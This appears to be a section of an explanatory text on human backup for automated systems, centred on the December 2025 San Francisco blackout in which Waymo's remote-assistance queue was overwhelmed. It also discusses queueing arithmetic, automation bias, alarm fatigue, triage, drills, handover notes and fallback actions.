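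## Can people take over when many unusual cases arrive at once?

Handing a case to a person only helps if someone is free to take it. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, leaving traffic lights dark on streets where Waymo's driverless cars were running. Waymo had already built the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But some cars sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the intersection for an answer. The requests piled up, and the waiting cars blocked streets.

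In most of the failures described so far, a system acted when it should have called a person, but these cars did call and the people couldn't answer in time.

### What happened in the blackout

Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for about five hours. Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that it suspended service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself.

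The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic as well as those stopped at dark signals. It also counts stops rather than cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, more than the number of Waymo cars in the area.

The city's emergency services had trouble reaching the company too. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday, but said it could not fully separate the cars' effects from the blackout's.

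Soon after the outage, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested three possible causes: the cars lost their wireless connection, they rejected the advice they received, or Waymo managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's own account supports an overloaded queue. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also lists a loss of 5G service as a cause, which Waymo's filing does not mention. The two problems could have occurred in different places.

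### Why the requests arrived together

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This can be enough on a normal day. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo says that workers answer in seconds on average and that the cars resolve most of their questions before anyone replies.

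This kind of staffing relies on the cars needing help at different times. That assumption fails in a novel event because many cars need help with the same problem at once.

Suppose 40 operators each answer one request a minute, so that together they can clear 2,400 an hour, and they normally receive 600. If the requests are independent, the hourly number will rarely differ from 600 by more than about 50, and a long queue will almost never form. Then the power fails, and requests arrive at a rate of 4,800 an hour:

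| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1,200 | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2,400 | 60 minutes |

The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall back to 600 an hour after 30 minutes, the operators can reduce the backlog by only 1,800 requests an hour, so they need another 40 minutes to clear it.

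Delays can also create more requests. A car that waits too long may block the car behind it, which then asks for help. If every two delayed requests lead, on average, to one more, 1,600 new problems an hour become 3,200 requests. That is more than the operators can clear, although they could easily have handled 1,600 before the queue formed. Retries caused the same kind of self-sustaining overload in SREGym. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in images of the blackout and warned that a poorly managed queue could make delays spiral.

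The queue also affects whether a handover is worthwhile. With the earlier costs of 50 for a handover and 1,000 for a wrong action, a system should act alone only if it is more than 95% sure. If a long wait raises the cost of a handover to 300, the threshold drops to 70%. A car that is 88% sure should hand over on a normal day but act alone during a surge. But a surge is also a sign that something unusual is happening, so the car's 88% estimate is less reliable than usual.

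### Are people better at novel events?

Even a person who answers immediately may not know what to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator gets the hardest cases but loses the practice that easier ones would have given. Bainbridge also noted that people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, which was the job of the operator in Uber's test car in Tempe.

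The mix of cases that remote driving assistants handle can change. Motional, another developer of driverless cars, told Markey's office that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. After its software improved, the share fell to about 6%. Today's staff therefore get much less practice with what used to be the most common problem, though these figures don't show that the remaining cases are harder.

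Experts also depend on past cases. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they rarely compared several options. They recognized a situation as a familiar type, thought of a response that usually works, imagined carrying it out, and used it if they foresaw no problem. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making. It is fast and works well for people with long experience of similar events.

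One of Klein's best-known cases, in *Sources of Power* (1998), involves a wrong match. A lieutenant led a crew into a house to fight what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterward. The main fire was in the basement, which the lieutenant hadn't known existed. The crew survived because the lieutenant noticed that the fire wasn't behaving like a kitchen fire and left without waiting for a better explanation.

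People often keep the familiar explanation too. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason describes two habits people rely on when their information is incomplete. They look for a remembered situation with similar features, and if several fit, they favor the one they have met most often. A classifier does roughly the same when it combines likelihoods with priors, and it fails in the same way when the true cause is new. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, mistook a database error for an attack after recently facing record attacks.

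People's main advantage may be access to evidence the system doesn't have. At Michigan, the nurses could see the patients, and a remote worker may learn from the news that the power is out across a city. That advantage shrinks when the worker sees only what the system sends and has less than a minute to answer.

### When a person trusts a wrong diagnosis

A handover that includes the system's diagnosis can mislead the person who receives it. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. All ten suggestions in the first set were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

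| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Training people to use AI does not reliably stop them from following its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other group. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases,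 the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points.

Both experiments used ordinary medical cases. Wrong advice could do more damage in a novel event, because the person has less knowledge to check it against. But an obviously strange event might also make people more suspicious of the advice.

A person can also introduce the mistake. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The preliminary report doesn't explain the worker's answer.

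Waymo designs its cars to reject unsafe suggestions, but this car accepted incorrect information. Checking a proposed path for obstacles would not have caught the error, because the car could be required to stop even if the road ahead was clear.

### Too many alarms

Frequent unnecessary requests can make people slower to respond to the ones that matter. Hospital researchers call this alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. Reviewers checked 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms and found that about 89% were false.

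In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues used video to time nurses' responses to alarms. They report that nurses took longer to respond if they had recently had more alarms that required no action. The nurses weren't necessarily careless, since finishing another task first is often reasonable if nine alarms in ten are false, and a nurse with many alarms may also be busier.

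Novelty detectors are likely to cause the same problem, since most of their warnings can be false when new events are rare. Waymo's cars also add to the load because they may ask for advice even when they can confidently proceed. These extra checks do little harm while staff have time. But an operator who has confirmed hundreds of safe intersections may start to confirm them without checking carefully, and in a blackout the checks take up time that staff need for harder cases.

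### One decision for many cases

The most effective way to shorten the queue is to answer matching requests together. If 90% of the 4,800 hourly requests in the example are about how to treat a dark signal, one decision could answer all 4,320 of them. The operators could easily handle the remaining 480.

Waymo has adopted a version of this. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark intersections with fewer requests. A Waymo director told a city hearing in March that cars in a regional outage no longer need to contact remote staff about dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in these requests. In the queue example, the backlog grows by 40 requests a minute, so an alert that comes 30 minutes sooner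 prevents a backlog of 1,200.

A shared decision also spreads any mistake to every case. If operators answer 4,320 requests separately and get 1% wrong, they will make about 43 errors in different places. A single answer with a 1% chance of being wrong has the same expected number of errors, but if it is wrong, it is wrong for all 4,320 requests. A company can take more care over one important decision, though. Several experts could spend ten minutes on it, try it on a few cars and set a time for it to expire. Each car should also keep its own checks, so that permission to cross dark signals never stops it from yielding to a pedestrian in the road.

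### Who should get an answer first?

Grouping doesn't help with requests that really are different. A priority queue lets operators deal with the most harmful delays first, although it doesn't increase how many requests they can answer. Suppose 5% of the requests come from cars blocking an emergency vehicle. That is 240 an hour, or a tenth of what the 40 operators can handle, so those cars could get an answer almost immediately while the others wait slightly longer.

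Ranking cases by location, time spent waiting and the number of vehicles stuck behind a car is safer than ranking them by the system's own diagnosis, which may be wrong in a new event. Smith notes that one car may have to move before another can, so a queue that treats every car separately may send good advice to a car that has no room to follow it. Waymo told city officials that it had created a kind of triage system, according to SFCTA, but it would not disclose when it would add capacity to improve response times.

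Emergency services need a separate line so that an ambulance crew doesn't have to wait behind a thousand routine confirmations. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that a Waymo manager promised one that stays open during large events. Rules California adopted in April require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, so a car in heavy traffic may take much longer to leave.

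Keeping spare staff is a more expensive remedy. Handling 4,800 requests an hour would take 80 operators, who would be busy only an eighth of the time on a normal day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, has called for rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Companies could reduce the cost by training other employees to help in a surge.

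*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate how large a surge the staff could handle, so they can't easily judge how much backup is enough.

### Practicing for rare events

Spare staff need practice, or they will have the problem Bainbridge described. She recommended simulators but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies as well as specific responses. For a remote operator, one such strategy might be to check whether other cars have the same problem before responding to the first car.

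May Mobility, another driverless-car company, turns interactions that its staff handled poorly into simulations for training. This is a good source of realistic cases, but an operator working through a single case won't learn how the organization behaves with 1,200 requests waiting. To test that, a drill could send operators eight times their usual number of requests without warning, while other staff play dispatchers who need a car moved. The drill should measure both how quickly people answer and how long the company takes to notice that the requests share a cause.

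San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Smart Cities Dive reports that Matthew Wansley, a law professor, made a similar proposal for simulated emergencies in a paper published two months before the blackout. Philip Koopman, who also analyzed the Cruise crash, argues that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

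Regulators have so far relied mainly on written procedures. In May 2026, the utilities commission asked Waymo to describe how it protects riders during major disruptions. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the commission approved the company's expansion in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys. The commission's staff ruled that the objection was outside their review because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road.

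### What to put in a handover note

A handover note should begin with the evidence, then list what the system has tried and what happened, and give the system's own diagnosis last. This order gives the person a chance to form an opinion before seeing an answer that may be wrong. A car at a dark intersection might send this:

- The signal has been dark for 40 seconds, and 28 other cars within a mile have reported dark signals.
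- The car started to cross twice and stopped both times because cross traffic didn't yield.
- Two vehicles are waiting behind it, and there is room to pull over beyond the intersection.
- The car's diagnosis is a power failure, and it proposes to cross as at a four-way stop.

The second line matters most because it shows that the usual response has already failed. A yes-or-no question, like the one about the school bus, leaves out that kind of information. Motional's cars send the context along with a proposed plan. Including the plan is probably faster for the person but could also bias them toward it.

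Delaying the system's diagnosis protects people from bad advice partly by making them less likely to accept any advice, including good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterward, whether it was right or wrong. The delay therefore makes the most sense for cases that a trigger has marked as unusual, where the system's diagnosis is least reliable. For routine confirmations it would mainly waste time.

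### When nobody answers

Every request also needs a deadline and a fallback that the system can carry out without a reply. Waymo's cars look for a safe place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection with remote staff. But the connection can be stable while the staff are too busy to answer, and on December 20 some cars kept waiting. The fallback should begin when an answer is late, whatever the reason.

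A car that stops in the middle of an intersection as a fallback can delay an ambulance or provoke other drivers into dangerous maneuvers, even if it seems unlikely to hit anyone itself. According to Smith, a car that merely pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't qualify for the level of automation that Waymo claims, which requires a car to reach safety without human help. Markey's office makes the related point that pulling over works only if the car can get off the road without the advice it was waiting for.

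Waiting also causes more problems the longer it lasts. On July 4, 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks show stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Elsewhere that night, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Waiting may have been sensible for each car individually, but together they blocked the road.

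A good fallback therefore depends on what stopping would do in that particular situation:

| Situation | Problem with stopping | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic signal | The car blocks the intersection | Cross as at a four-way stop, or pull over before reaching it |
| Flooded street ahead | Water may rise around the car | Turn back before entering the water |
| Person who may be under the car | Traffic builds up behind | Stay still anyway, because moving could kill them |
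| Failing database | The outage continues | Make no risky changes, and copy the data elsewhere |

The system can choose correctly from this table only if it recognizes the situation, which it may fail to do when an incident is unfamiliar. If it can't recognize the situation, it should prefer an action that leaves other options open, such as stopping before an intersection instead of inside it.

A rule that fixes one failure can cause another. Waymo made its cars more decisive at dark signals, but decisiveness is dangerous on a flooded street. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. In November, it paused service in San Francisco after cars blocked intersections, apparently because they would not drive through water, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

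Pausing the whole service is another fallback, and it works best early because cars need clear roads to leave. In the December blackout, Waymo started calling some cars back at about 3 p.m., after its own facilities lost power, but kept carrying passengers for almost three more hours. The city received the most reports about Waymo's cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped.
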